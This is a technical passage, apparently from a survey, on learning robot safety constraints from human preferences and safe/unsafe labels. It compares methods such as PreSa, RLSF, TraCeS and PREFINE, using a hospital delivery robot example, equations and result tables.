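In the basic scenario, the car had to hold a target speed while keeping its lane and its distance. The researchers then changed the goal to pulling over to the right, but the penalty from the basic scenario was too strong and the car failed to pull over. Next they restored the original goal and blocked the road with three vehicles. The penalised car traded off the penalty against speed and tried to drive through them, while the constrained car stopped. Each scenario needed its own penalty weight, and even the smallest weight that kept the car within the limit earned less reward than the constraint did.

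The corridor robot would have the same problem. A penalty of 1.4 per unsafe step stops it from squeezing past a slow walker when the manoeuvre is worth 1.3. If it is carrying blood for an emergency and the engineers double the reward for progress, the manoeuvre is worth 2.6 and the penalty no longer stops it. A limit of 5 unsafe steps per delivery applies equally to both deliveries. The 2023 paper on demonstrations proves that two tasks can share a constraint even when no single penalty function makes the right policy optimal for both. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the weight on the learned constraint vary from task to task, as a multiplier does.

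Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues also designed their algorithm to choose which controllers to ask about. It skips any that are clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable, and any that earn less than an acceptable one it has already found. Controllers close to the limit need the most answers. In their analysis, halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number needed. With simulated yes-or-no feedback, the version with a guarantee of correctness took about 100,000 answers. Tuning the confidence intervals by hand reduced that to about 1,000, but without the guarantee. The car could break the constraint while the algorithm was learning, which is tolerable only in simulation.

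A learned constraint applies in a new setting only if people would give the same answers there. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues point out that passing bystanders at speed is more appropriate for a robot carrying urgent medical equipment than for one returning to its charger, so they attach a description of the errand to every video. A speed limit learned from one kind of errand may be too strict or too loose for another.

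## Separate safety judgements or one overall preference

The hospital could also ask the nurse only for an overall preference between two deliveries. The nurse would then have to decide how much progress to give up to avoid an unsafe step. Suppose one delivery earns a reward of 60 with 2 unsafe steps, and another earns 64 with 5. A nurse who subtracts one unit of reward for each unsafe step scores them 58 and 59 and prefers the second. A colleague who subtracts two units scores them 56 and 54 and prefers the first. If they were asked about task performance and safety separately, they would agree that the second delivery did the task better, that the first was safer, and that both stayed within a limit of 5 unsafe steps.

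A model trained on overall preferences learns only the combined score, and many ways of dividing that score into reward and cost fit the answers equally well. Asking about the task and safety separately avoids this problem but requires three answers for each pair of recordings (one task comparison and two safety labels) instead of one. Gong and colleagues used human labels to test whether the extra work is worthwhile, and Lin and Brown (2026) used simulated labels in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*.

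### A policy trained directly on the answers

PreSa ("preference and safety alignment"), a method by Gong and colleagues, trains on stored recordings, so the robot causes no accidents during training. It adjusts the policy until the policy's action probabilities account for people's comparisons and safety judgements. Unlike Safe RLHF, it learns no reward or cost model.

Training starts with behaviour cloning, which is plain imitation of all the recordings, safe and unsafe. This produces a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. After that, each segment $\tau$ has a score that compares the policy in training with the reference:

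$$\ell_\pi(\tau)=\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

The score is positive if the policy makes the recorded actions more probable, overall, than the reference does.

For task comparisons, PreSa builds on contrastive preference learning. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the total advantage of the actions, measured against the best possible policy, instead of their total reward. If the corridor robot waits ten seconds for a stretcher to pass, it earns no reward. But if waiting was the best choice, its advantage is close to zero, so the wait does not count against the segment.

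Now suppose a policy $\pi^*$ maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The advantage of an action then equals $\alpha\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ removes the need for a reward model:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ does the task better})=\sigma\big(\alpha[\ell_\pi(\tau_1)-\ell_\pi(\tau_2)]\big).$$

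The comparison loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded answer:

$$L_{\text{task}}=-\log\sigma\big(\alpha[\ell_\pi(\tau^+)-\ell_\pi(\tau^-)]\big),$$

where $\tau^+$ is the segment the person preferred and $\tau^-$ is the other one.

Safety labels use the same score with a scale of their own, $\beta$, and measure it against the average $z$ of $\beta\ell_\pi$ over all segments. With $y=+1$ for a safe segment and $y=-1$ for an unsafe one, the probability of the label and the safety loss are

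$$p(y\mid\tau)=\sigma\big(y\,[\beta\,\ell_\pi(\tau)-z]\big),\qquad L_{\text{safety}}=\mathbb{E}\big[w_y\,(1-p(y\mid\tau))\big].$$

The weights $w_y$ compensate for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe segments. In one set of recordings of a rolling ball, only 4,045 of 20,000 segments were safe. Without the weights, the average cost over four tasks rose from 0.29 to 3.72 times the limit.

Gong and colleagues then turn the safety loss into a constraint. Ideally, the policy would give every label a probability of at least $\delta$, which they set to 0.9 or 0.95 depending on the test suite. Training enforces this only on average:

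$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{task}}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[p(y\mid\tau)]\ge\delta .$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\nu\ge 0$ joins the two parts:

$$L=\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{task}}]+\nu\,\big(\delta-\mathbb{E}[p(y\mid\tau)]\big).$$

In the version they train, the weights $w_y$ also apply inside the second term.

In this example, two 12-second segments from the corridor, one safe and one unsafe, are each 120 steps long, with $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=1$ and $z=0$. If the policy makes each action in the safe segment 2.5% more probable than the reference does, the score is $120\times\ln 1.025=2.96$ and the label "safe" gets a probability of 95%. If it also makes each action in the unsafe segment 2.5% less probable, the label "unsafe" gets 95% too. If the nurse also said that the safe segment did the task better, that answer gets a probability of 77%, while the opposite answer would get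 23%. With the opposite answer, the comparison loss works against the constraint, and $\nu$ sets the weight of each.

The value $\delta=0.95$ measures how well the policy's action probabilities separate the safe recordings from the unsafe ones. It does not mean that 95% of deliveries will be safe. Because it is an average, a policy can meet it by assigning the correct label a probability of 1 on nine segments in ten and 0.5 on the tenth. The cost threshold affects the policy only through the labels, so a hospital that later wants a stricter limit has to collect labels again.

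Gong and colleagues prove that the average label probability on the stored segments is close to what it would be on new segments from the same source. With 20,000 labels, the bound allows a difference of about one percentage point for sampling error, plus a term that depends on how flexible the policy network is. The bound does not apply to the different states that the trained policy reaches by acting differently from the recordings, although they present the result as assurance that the policy will stay safe when deployed.

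### Results with simulated labels

The main tests cover 38 simulated tasks, with simulated labels, three cost thresholds and three random seeds. Costs are divided by the threshold, so a cost of 1 or less is within the limit. Reward is on a scale from the lowest to the highest reward in the recordings. The table gives average reward and then average cost for each suite, and the last column is a count from the per-task results.

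| Method | Safety Gym (21 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 0.25, 1.23 | 0.41, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.51 | 31 of 38 |
| Safe RLHF adaptation | 0.32, 1.70 | 0.59, 1.49 | 0.37, 1.25 | 12 of 38 |
| Same algorithm with true reward and cost | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 | 21 of 38 |
| Imitating safe trajectories only | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 | 31 of 38 |

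PreSa exceeded the cost limit on seven tasks. Its cost was 1.87 times the limit in CarButton1 and 5.89 times the limit in the speed-limited HopperVelocity task. The paper's main table covers only 10 of the 21 Safety Gym tasks. PreSa's average cost is 0.78 times the limit on those 10 tasks, but 1.23 times the limit on all 21.

The Safe RLHF adaptation uses its learned models to train a constrained decision transformer, a network that chooses actions to suit a target reward and a cost budget. The adaptation stayed within the limit on far fewer tasks than PreSa. The transformer stayed within the limit on only 21 tasks even with the true reward and cost, so errors in the learned models explain only part of the gap.

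The last row of the table shows plain imitation of the trajectories whose true cost was under the threshold. This method kept as many tasks within the limit as PreSa did and earned more reward in two of the three suites. It is grouped with the methods that use the true cost, but *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) points out that it needs only a yes-or-no judgement on each trajectory. However, it needs that judgement for every trajectory in the collection, while PreSa learns from a sample of segments.

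PreSa's results also depend on its settings. On Bullet Safety Gym, Gong and colleagues varied $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\delta$ and the balance between safe and unsafe segments, one at a time. The chosen settings gave an average cost of 0.81. Every other value they tried gave an average above 1, and changing $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.6 raised it to 2.12. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.95 to 0.85 reduced the number of tasks within the limit from seven of eight to four. Gong and colleagues describe the method as robust to $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. In simulation, the true cost shows which settings work, but a hospital would have to find them with extra safety labels or trial runs.

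Gong and colleagues ran two other tests of what to ask people. In the first, they merged the answers into a single mark, positive only if a segment was both safe and better at the task than its partner. On Bullet Safety Gym, this lowered the average reward from 0.41 to 0.23 and raised the cost from 0.81 to 1.27. In the second, they kept the answers separate but discarded every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe, including pairs in which both were. Reward fell to 0.05 and cost rose to 1.77. So it is worth asking the nurse which of two unsafe deliveries made better progress, even though the robot should imitate neither.

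The results on how many answers the method needs are more encouraging. The average cost on the same suite fell from 2.01 with 100 pairs to 1.09 with 500 and 0.84 with 2,000, which is close to the result for the full 10,000. But 2,000 pairs still require 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 safety labels.

### The test with human labels

Gong and colleagues ran their human study on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. For every pair of recordings, they collected a task comparison, safety labels and an overall preference. They collected each in a separate session, with the recordings in a new random order, to make one judgement less likely to influence the next. They then trained one policy with each of three methods: PreSa, using the task comparisons and safety labels; contrastive preference learning, using only the overall preferences; and the Safe RLHF adaptation.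 Human evaluators judged the resulting drives without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Safe at the intersection | Safe in the U-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 85% |
| Overall preferences | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Safe RLHF adaptation | 70% | 55% | 63% |

PreSa also scored highest on task completion. With its score set to 1, the method using overall preferences scored 0.91 and the Safe RLHF adaptation scored 0.87.

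The comparison that tests separate questions is 85% against 77%, and the samples behind it are small. The evaluators judged 10 trajectories per method for each of 3 random seeds. If that applies to each task, every method has 60 runs. Treating the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{60}+\frac{0.77\times0.23}{60}}\approx 0.07 ,$$

so a gap of 8 percentage points is about one standard error. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Runs that share a seed come from the same trained policy and are probably not independent, which makes the evidence weaker still. For the gap to reach two standard errors, each method would need about 190 independent runs.

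PreSa also got three answers for each pair, while the policy trained on overall preferences got one. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of answers, or the same amount of the labellers' time. PreSa's advantage might then shrink, because the other policy could train on three times as many pairs.

The Safe RLHF adaptation also used separate safety judgements, but it produced fewer safe drives than the policy trained on overall preferences. The 22-point gap between Safe RLHF and PreSa is nearly three standard errors. On this evidence, the training method matters at least as much as the question people are asked. Even the best of the three policies drove unsafely in about one run in seven.

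### A safety rule shared by people with different goals

Many organisations already have data on the overall preferences of people who wanted different things. For example, pharmacists may prefer fast deliveries and ward staff may prefer slow, quiet ones, but everybody objects to near misses. Lin and Brown study whether a robot can learn this shared objection from such data and apply it to a new task, such as collecting laundry, whose reward ignores safety.

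They model each person's reward as the sum of a personal part and a shared part:

$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a).$$

Here $z$ stands for the person's goal, which the learner does not observe. The shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe action and 0 for any other. Their first theorem concerns a single reward model trained on everybody's comparisons together. If trajectories have $L$ steps and

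$$K>2L\,\max|r_{\text{user}}|,$$

then, with unlimited data, the model ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

The proof uses the worst case. Suppose personal rewards in the corridor lie between −1 and 1 per step. Over 600 steps, they total at least −600 for the safe run and at most 600 for the unsafe run, a difference of at most 1,200. If the penalty for one unsafe step is more than 1,200, everyone prefers the safe run regardless of their goal, and the model learns a preference that all the data support.

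This condition is demanding, and Lin and Brown's experiments do not meet it. They set $K=10$ because larger penalties hampered exploration. In their Run task, a ball rolls at a target speed between two lines it should not cross. The personal reward is at most 1 per step and segments last 64 steps, so the theorem requires $K>128$. With $K=10$, a simulated user who wants speed could prefer a fast segment with one unsafe step to a slow, safe one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the learned reward was still higher for safe trajectories than for unsafe ones in the two tasks they plotted, although the theorem does not guarantee this result.

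A second theorem describes what happens when one group supplies most of the answers. With unlimited data, the learned reward ranks trajectories by how often each would win against a randomly chosen rival, averaged over all users. Groups with more data count for more in that average. Let there be $n$ trajectories. For each pair on which the groups disagree, count the trajectories that the large group ranks between the two, and let $N$ be the smallest such count. If the large group's share of the data exceeds

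$$\frac{n-1}{N+n},$$

the learned ranking is exactly that group's ranking. With 100 trajectories and $N=20$, the share is 82.5%. With $N=0$, it is 99%. Smaller majorities can still tilt the ranking without taking it over completely.

A reward learned mostly from pharmacists includes their preference for speed as well as the shared dislike of near misses, so adding it to the laundry task's reward brings in both.

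### Combining skills instead of rewards

Lin and Brown therefore avoid adding rewards. Their alternative has three steps:

1. An encoder network reads 16 comparisons from the same person and summarises that person's goal as four numbers. A reward model learns to predict the person's answers from this summary.
2. A policy learns to behave as each summary implies. Each setting of the four numbers then amounts to a skill, such as "deliver fast and safely" or "deliver quietly and safely". One version trains the policy on the learned reward, and the other uses contrastive preference learning.
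3. For the new task, the skills stay fixed. A second policy chooses a skill at every step and learns only from the new task's reward. A penalty keeps it close to the range of goals found in the data.

If every skill avoids unsafe actions, switching between them should avoid them too, but the proof assumes that a safe continuation exists after each switch. For example, a robot in a corridor that switches from a fast skill to a turning skill close to a patient may not have room to brake.

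The argument also fails for a limit on total cost. Lin and Brown give the example of two skills over two steps, one with a cost of 1 at the first step and the other with a cost of 1 at the second. Each skill stays within a limit of 1, but switching from the first to the second after one step gives a total of 2. Staying with one skill for the whole run avoids this but is less flexible.

The experiments cover six simulated tasks with simulated labels. The stored recordings mix safe and unsafe behaviour. In the table, a reward of 0 matches a random policy and a reward of 1 matches an oracle trained on the true cost. A cost of 1 matches a policy trained only on the new task's reward. These costs are not comparable with PreSa's because a cost of 1 is not a threshold here.

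| What the learner gets | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The true cost (oracle) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Safety comparisons; learned reward added to the new task's | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Overall preferences; learned reward added with equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Overall preferences; skills trained on a learned reward | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Overall preferences; skills trained directly | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison of separate and mixed answers in either study, because their training procedures are similar and they differ mainly in what the comparisons reflect. Separate answers gave more reward and a fifth of the cost, though mixed answers did as well on two of the ball tasks. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with a speed limit, mixed answers gave a reward of 0.44, compared with 0.93 for separate ones, and roughly eight times the cost. The average of 1.04 would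 be 0.98 without the Swimmer task.

The skill method recovered most of the performance lost by mixing the answers. When the robot could also practise the new task in simulation, asking about safety separately brought no measurable gain. The two versions scored 0.95 and 0.93 for reward, both with a cost of 0.02, and separate safety comparisons scored 0.95 with the same cost.

Lin and Brown then gave one group ten times as much data as each of the others. For the method that adds rewards, the average reward over ten weights fell from 1.07 to 0.93, and the average cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. When the learned reward had a weight of 0.9, the policy was safe on every task but did well only on those that suited the majority. The skill methods barely changed on average, with rewards of 0.92 and 0.91 and costs of 0.03 and 0.04. The exception was HalfCheetah, where the cost of the directly trained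 skills rose from 0.03 to 0.14.

These results required a very large number of answers. In the balanced experiments, each group of simulated users answered 5,000 sets of 16 comparisons. With two to four groups, that is 160,000 to 320,000 answers per task. At ten seconds each, 320,000 answers would take a person almost 900 hours.

The comparisons also have to be grouped by person. When Lin and Brown made the groups smaller but kept the total number of comparisons the same, safety declined much more than task performance. With only a few comparisons from each person, two unsafe runs may be compared with each other but never with a safe one, and the encoder can wrongly treat the less dangerous run as something the person wanted.

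### Making an existing policy safer

A hospital may already have a robot that delivers well but passes people too closely. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts from this kind of policy and fine-tunes it on 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories, without using a reward or cost model. It sorts the trajectories by true cost, so here too the labels are simulated. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) also learns from a small set of unsafe recordings but uses them to train an explicit cost model.

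PREFINE adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for language models that makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. A chatbot can give two answers to the same prompt, but two robot recordings rarely pass through exactly the same state. Verma and colleagues therefore create the missing alternative. For each state in a safe recording, they draw an action from the current policy and train the policy to favour the recorded action over it. For an unsafe recording, they do the reverse. With $a^+$ for the favoured action and $a^-$ for the other, the loss at each state is

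$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right]\right).$$

The method adds a term that rewards imitating the safe recordings. The drawn action is not always the worse one, and many moments in an unsafe delivery are harmless, so some of these comparisons favour the worse action. The imitation term steadies training despite these errors. Without it, the policy became safer but soon lost most of its reward.

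Across 12 simulated tasks, Verma and colleagues reduced the policies' average cost from 5.65 times the limit to 0.36 times. One task, CarCircle, remained over the limit at 1.23. They describe task performance as retained, but the average reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65. In AntVelocity, the cost dropped from 8.04 to 0.13 with no loss of reward, while in BallRun the robot lost more than half its reward.

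PREFINE's data also reflect both reward and cost, because its 100 safe trajectories come from the better-performing safe ones. In a hospital, the nurse could label deliveries safe or unsafe, and the engineers could then pick the quickest safe ones from the robot's logs.

### Which question to ask

Overall preferences make sense when they have already been collected, when people only have time to give one answer per pair, or when people cannot easily say what counts as unsafe but know which run they prefer. Lin and Brown's skill method can then recover a safety rule if the raters agree on it and have different goals. If they all have the same goal, the data contain only one skill, and the robot has nothing to combine for a new task. If only some of them tolerate near misses, they do not share a safety rule. Lin and Brown leave open whether real people's answers have the structure the method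 assumes.

Separate questions are the better choice for a hospital starting from nothing that expects the robot's tasks to change. The laundry robot can keep the safety labels from medicine deliveries and discard the task comparisons. Labels also set the limit between safe and unsafe, which comparisons cannot do. The experimental evidence is weaker than these arguments. It shows a clear advantage with simulated labels in some tasks, but a gap of about one standard error with human labels.

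Separate answers can also serve different purposes. *Certified Safety Curation* uses comparisons to score trajectories and keeps the safety labels out of training, so that it can later use them to decide whether to certify the result. A method that trains on its labels needs a second set for that check, or has to split the first. Training on a small set of labels is also unreliable. When the paper trained on labels alone, with 100 per task, which tasks came out safe depended heavily on which trajectories were labelled. Two independent draws of labels produced lists of safe tasks that agreed at only 0.61 on average, where 1 means identical lists.

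## Turning safe/unsafe labels into a cost for each step

PPO-Lagrangian needs a cost at every step, but a safety label covers a whole delivery or segment. If the nurse marks a one-minute delivery unsafe, any of its 600 steps could be the reason. The robot may have cut in front of a wheelchair, or passed a visitor too fast ten seconds earlier. PreSa avoids this problem by training the policy directly on the labels. Other methods estimate how much each step contributed to the label, which gives a cost that any constrained training algorithm can use.

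Under the any-moment rule, a "safe" label means that all 600 steps were safe, while an "unsafe" label means only that at least one was unsafe, which leaves $2^{600}-1$ possible combinations. Researchers call learning from such labels multiple-instance learning. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) defines it in terms of bags: a bag is positive if it holds at least one positive item, and the learner sees the labels of the bags but not of the items. Here the segments are the bags and the steps are the items. A single unsafe segment can't show which step was unsafe, but many segments together can show which kinds of steps recur in the unsafe ones.

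### Why multiplying probabilities fails

The obvious approach is to train a network that estimates $p(s,a)$, the probability that a step is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the network's prediction for a segment of $T$ steps is

$$P=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(s_t,a_t).$$

Training would then maximize the probability of the recorded labels, with a loss of $-\log P$ for each safe segment and $-\log(1-P)$ for each unsafe one.

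The product shrinks toward zero as segments get longer. If the network gives every step a 99% chance of being safe, the predicted chance that a 1,000-step segment is safe is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. For the corridor robot's 600 steps, it is about 0.0024, even though no single step looks unsafe.

The collapse also ruins the training signal. For an unsafe segment, the derivative of the loss with respect to one step's probability is

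$$\frac{P}{p(s_t,a_t)\,(1-P)}.$$

If the network gives each of 1,000 steps a 99% chance of being safe, the derivative for an unsafe label has a magnitude of about 0.00004, compared with about 1 for a safe label. Unsafe labels then have almost no effect on the network, because the product $P$ already predicts "unsafe" almost perfectly. If training then raises every step to 99.999%, $P$ becomes 0.99 and the derivative for an unsafe label rises to about 100. When Chirra and colleagues tried to train on this loss, the gradients were large and soon either vanished or exploded.

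### Giving every step its segment's label

Their solution is RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), the method that later work uses as its main point of comparison. It replaces $1-\prod p$, the probability that at least one step was unsafe, with $\prod(1-p)$, the probability that every step was. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss for a segment splits into separate terms for its steps:

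$$L=-\sum_{t}\big[\,y\log p(s_t,a_t)+(1-y)\log(1-p(s_t,a_t))\,\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 for a safe segment and 0 for an unsafe one. This is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier in which every step inherits its segment's label. No long product remains, and the gradients stay stable.

The probability that all steps were unsafe cannot exceed the probability that at least one was, so the new loss is an upper bound on the original. Reducing the new loss lowers that bound, but this is a weak guarantee because the bound can be far above the original loss. Taken literally, the new loss counts one near miss as 600 unsafe steps.

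RLSF works because the resulting mistakes fall on only one side. An unsafe step always makes its segment unsafe, so it always inherits the correct label. A harmless step inherits "safe" from some segments and "unsafe" from others. Suppose a step appears in $g$ safe segments and $b$ unsafe ones. Its share of the loss is $-g\log p-b\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at

$$p=\frac{g}{g+b}.$$

RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if $p$ is below one half, meaning the step appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Otherwise the cost is 0.

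Suppose a harmless step, such as rolling past the lifts at walking pace, appears in 20 safe deliveries and 30 unsafe ones. The formula gives $p=20/50=0.4$, so the step gets a cost of 1 although its true cost is 0. The robot may then avoid the lifts unnecessarily.

This can happen even when the lifts are far from the trouble. If 60% of labelled deliveries are unsafe, any harmless step that occurs in every delivery has $p=0.4$, including the first metre outside the pharmacy. This makes RLSF unreliable early in training, when an unskilled robot produces mostly unsafe runs.

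Adding 15 safe deliveries that pass the lifts would correct the error, bringing the counts to 35 safe and 30 unsafe and raising $p$ to 0.54. Shorter segments also help. Suppose the engineers cut each of the original deliveries into five segments. If the near miss happened in a different segment from the lifts in 24 of the 30 unsafe deliveries, the step appears in 44 safe segments and 6 unsafe ones, and $p$ rises to 0.88.

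### Why the error can only overstate the cost

A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so $g=0$, $p=0$ and the learned cost is 1, which is correct. A harmless step gets a learned cost of either 0 or 1. At every step, then, the learned cost is at least as high as the true one. Adding up the steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat C(\tau)]=\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]+\mathbb{E}[\text{number of harmless steps with } b>g].$$

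The last term cannot be negative, so a policy that meets the threshold under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. If the corridor robot averages 3 unsafe steps per delivery and spends 4 wrongly flagged steps near the lifts, its learned cost is 7. With a threshold of 5, training rejects this policy even though its true cost is 3. As long as certain conditions hold, training cannot make the opposite mistake of accepting a policy whose true cost exceeds the threshold.

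One condition of the proof is that the labelled data cover every combination of state and action. For a step that never appears, the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Real states are continuous and rarely repeat exactly, so in practice a neural network estimates the missing values from similar states. The proof does not cover these estimates.

The labels must also be correct. The cut-off at one half gives some protection against mistakes, because an unsafe step that appears in ten segments loses its cost only if the nurse overlooks it in at least five. But it doesn't protect against hazards that are easy to miss every time, such as a wheel passing close to a trailing oxygen tube.

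Finally, someone has to know the threshold, and it must be a number of unsafe steps, because that is what the learned cost counts. The labels must also follow the any-moment rule. If the nurse calls a delivery safe because it contains only three unsafe steps, those steps appear in safe segments, and the learned cost can be too low.

### RLSF in simulation

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks, with six random seeds and labels from a program that had access to the true cost. In seven of the tasks, one label covered an entire run and the threshold was zero. In the Goal and Push tasks, the program labelled each step and the threshold was 35 or 40 unsafe steps. The table compares RLSF's averages with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost.

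| Task | Each label covers | Return, RLSF / oracle | Unsafe steps, RLSF / oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 steps | 36.4 / 45.3 | 1.9% / 0.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 steps | 2,113 / 2,787 | 0.06% / 0.42% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 steps | 2,783 / 2,947 | 0.05% / 0.16% |
| Point Goal (limit 40) | 1 step | 24.7 / 26.2 | 35.1 / 34.2 |
| Car Goal (limit 40) | 1 step | 24.3 / 27.4 | 41.3 / 41.7 |
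| Car Push (limit 35) | 1 step | 1.5 / 3.1 | 27.7 / 20.5 |

These are good results for a method that never sees the true cost. Two baselines did much worse, even though they received a label for every run the robot made. They learned to imitate acceptable runs and avoid unacceptable ones, without working out a cost for each step. On HalfCheetah, one violated the speed limit in 59% of steps, and the other hardly ran at all, with a return of 257.

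On Car Goal, RLSF's average cost was slightly over the limit. This is consistent with the theory, which covers policies that satisfy the learned constraint but doesn't guarantee that training will find one. The oracle, which had the true cost, also went over. The excess of 1.25 is smaller than the standard error of 2.27, so the policy optimiser is a more likely cause than the learned cost. The tasks with a threshold of zero have a similar gap. On Point Circle, the violation rate of 1.9% amounts to between nine and ten unsafe steps per run, where the constraint allows none.

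The amount of labelling is a more serious problem. Point Circle took about 890 labels, one for each run shown to the evaluator. Point Goal took about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps with a label on each step, or 7.9 million labels. At one second each, a person would need more than 2,000 hours. Chirra and colleagues labelled each step in Goal and Push because the robot touches the small obstacles only briefly, so an unsafe label on a longer segment would also cover hundreds of harmless steps. When they tried longer segments on Point Goal, the learned cost overstated the danger much more than on Point Circle, and performance dropped significantly. They also labelled single steps in their driving simulator, because an untrained car drove so badly that nearly every longer segment would have been unsafe.

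RLSF therefore saves the most work on tasks where violations last a while, such as leaving a permitted zone or exceeding a speed limit. Brief contact with small objects is closer to what a hospital worries about, but the published results for it rely on labels that no person could realistically supply.

Overstated costs can also persist. If the robot learns to avoid the lifts, it stops making deliveries that pass them, so the nurse never gets to label the safe ones that would correct the mistake. An understated cost can be corrected because the robot keeps visiting the dangerous place and collects new unsafe labels. Chirra and colleagues suggest that persistent overstated costs partly explain the overly cautious policies they got when the method kept only about the last two rounds of labels, though they did not test this explanation separately. In tests by Li and colleagues, RLSF also had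 the lowest return and the lowest cost of the methods compared, which suggests that its constraint was too tight.

### Using a learned cost on a different robot

Chirra and colleagues also tested whether they could use a cost learned on one robot to train another. They learned the cost on Point and used it to train the four-legged Doggo from scratch, with no new labels. They gave the cost network only the readings that describe the surroundings, such as the distances to obstacles and boundaries, and left out the robot's own speed and acceleration, which differ between the two bodies.

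| Doggo's task | Cost used in training | Return | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | True cost | 2.69 | 0.63% |
| Circle | Learned on Point | 2.00 | 0.18% |
| Goal (limit 40) | True cost | 1.45 | 40.9 |
| Goal (limit 40) | Learned on Point | 1.20 | 37.3 |

With the transferred cost, Doggo earned 17% to 26% less return and was somewhat safer, which is consistent with a conservative cost. The experiment used only three seeds, and the differences in safety on the Goal task are within the standard errors.

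The transfer works because the true constraint in these tasks depends on the robot's position, not its type. A hospital could reuse a learned rule about restricted areas when it replaces a small cart with a larger one. A rule about passing distance is harder to reuse, because patients may want a heavy trolley to stay further away than a light one, and the original labels contain no evidence about that. Leaving out the robot's speed also makes it impossible to learn any constraint that depends on speed, including the corridor robot's.

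### TraCeS: learning without a known threshold

In many settings nobody can say how many unsafe steps are tolerable, but people can still say when a run has become unacceptable. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) assumes that neither the cost nor the threshold is known. Each label covers a run from its start up to some moment and records whether the run is still acceptable at that point. The method also assumes that a violation is irreversible, so once a delivery has become unacceptable, careful driving cannot make it acceptable again.

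TraCeS estimates the probability that the run is still acceptable after each step. If that probability is $q_t$ after step $t$, the factor for the step is $f_t=q_t/q_{t-1}$, with $q_0=1$. Multiplying the factors for a run of $T$ steps cancels everything except the last probability:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} f_t=\frac{q_1}{1}\cdot\frac{q_2}{q_1}\cdots\frac{q_T}{q_{T-1}}=q_T .$$

Each factor lies between 0 and 1 because, under the assumption, the probability can never rise. Suppose the corridor robot's probability is 0.98 after 20 seconds, and its next step brings it too close to a wheelchair, which halves the probability to 0.49. That step has a factor of 0.5. Later harmless steps have factors close to 1, even though the delivery as a whole is now doubtful.

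Taking minus the logarithm turns each factor into a cost,

$$\tilde c_t=-\log f_t ,$$

so a factor of 1 costs nothing and a factor of 0.5 costs 0.69. The costs of a whole run add up to $-\log q_T$.

This method also multiplies one number per step, which made RLSF's original formula collapse. To keep it trainable, Low and colleagues have the network output the logarithm of each factor directly, so training adds logarithms instead of multiplying small probabilities, and they don't let it output a logarithm below −7. Labels at checkpoints along the run let the network learn from short products as well as long ones. They also train the network on existing recordings before the robot starts training.

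The network has a memory that summarises the run so far, so the same action can have different costs at different times. This matters when the hidden rule limits a total. If the corridor robot may take five unsafe steps, the delivery becomes unacceptable at the sixth. A well-trained network gives most of the cost to that step, although the first may have been just as dangerous. Low and colleagues therefore describe the learned costs as a signal for controlling the robot, not a reconstruction of the true cost. RLSF is designed to identify which steps are dangerous in themselves, so its cost remains usable if the hospital changes the limit from five to three. A TraCeS cost, like a PreSa policy, has the old limit built in.

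The policy also receives the memory's summary, because it would otherwise have no information about how much of its allowance the robot had used. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024), an earlier paper with a similar network, used rules that depend on the recent past, such as a limit on average speed over the last 50 steps. A policy without the summary did worse on three of the tasks.

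### The budget of 0.105

Low and colleagues want at least a share $\rho$ of runs to be acceptable, and they set $\rho=0.9$. This is a minimum share of acceptable trajectories, the kind of constraint that does not split into steps. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t f_t\Big]\ge\rho .$$

Jensen's inequality provides a way to split it. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

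$$\log\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t f_t\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log f_t\Big].$$

If the right-hand side is at least $\log\rho$, the left-hand side must be too. Changing the signs gives a constraint on an average total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\tilde c_t\Big]\le-\log\rho .$$

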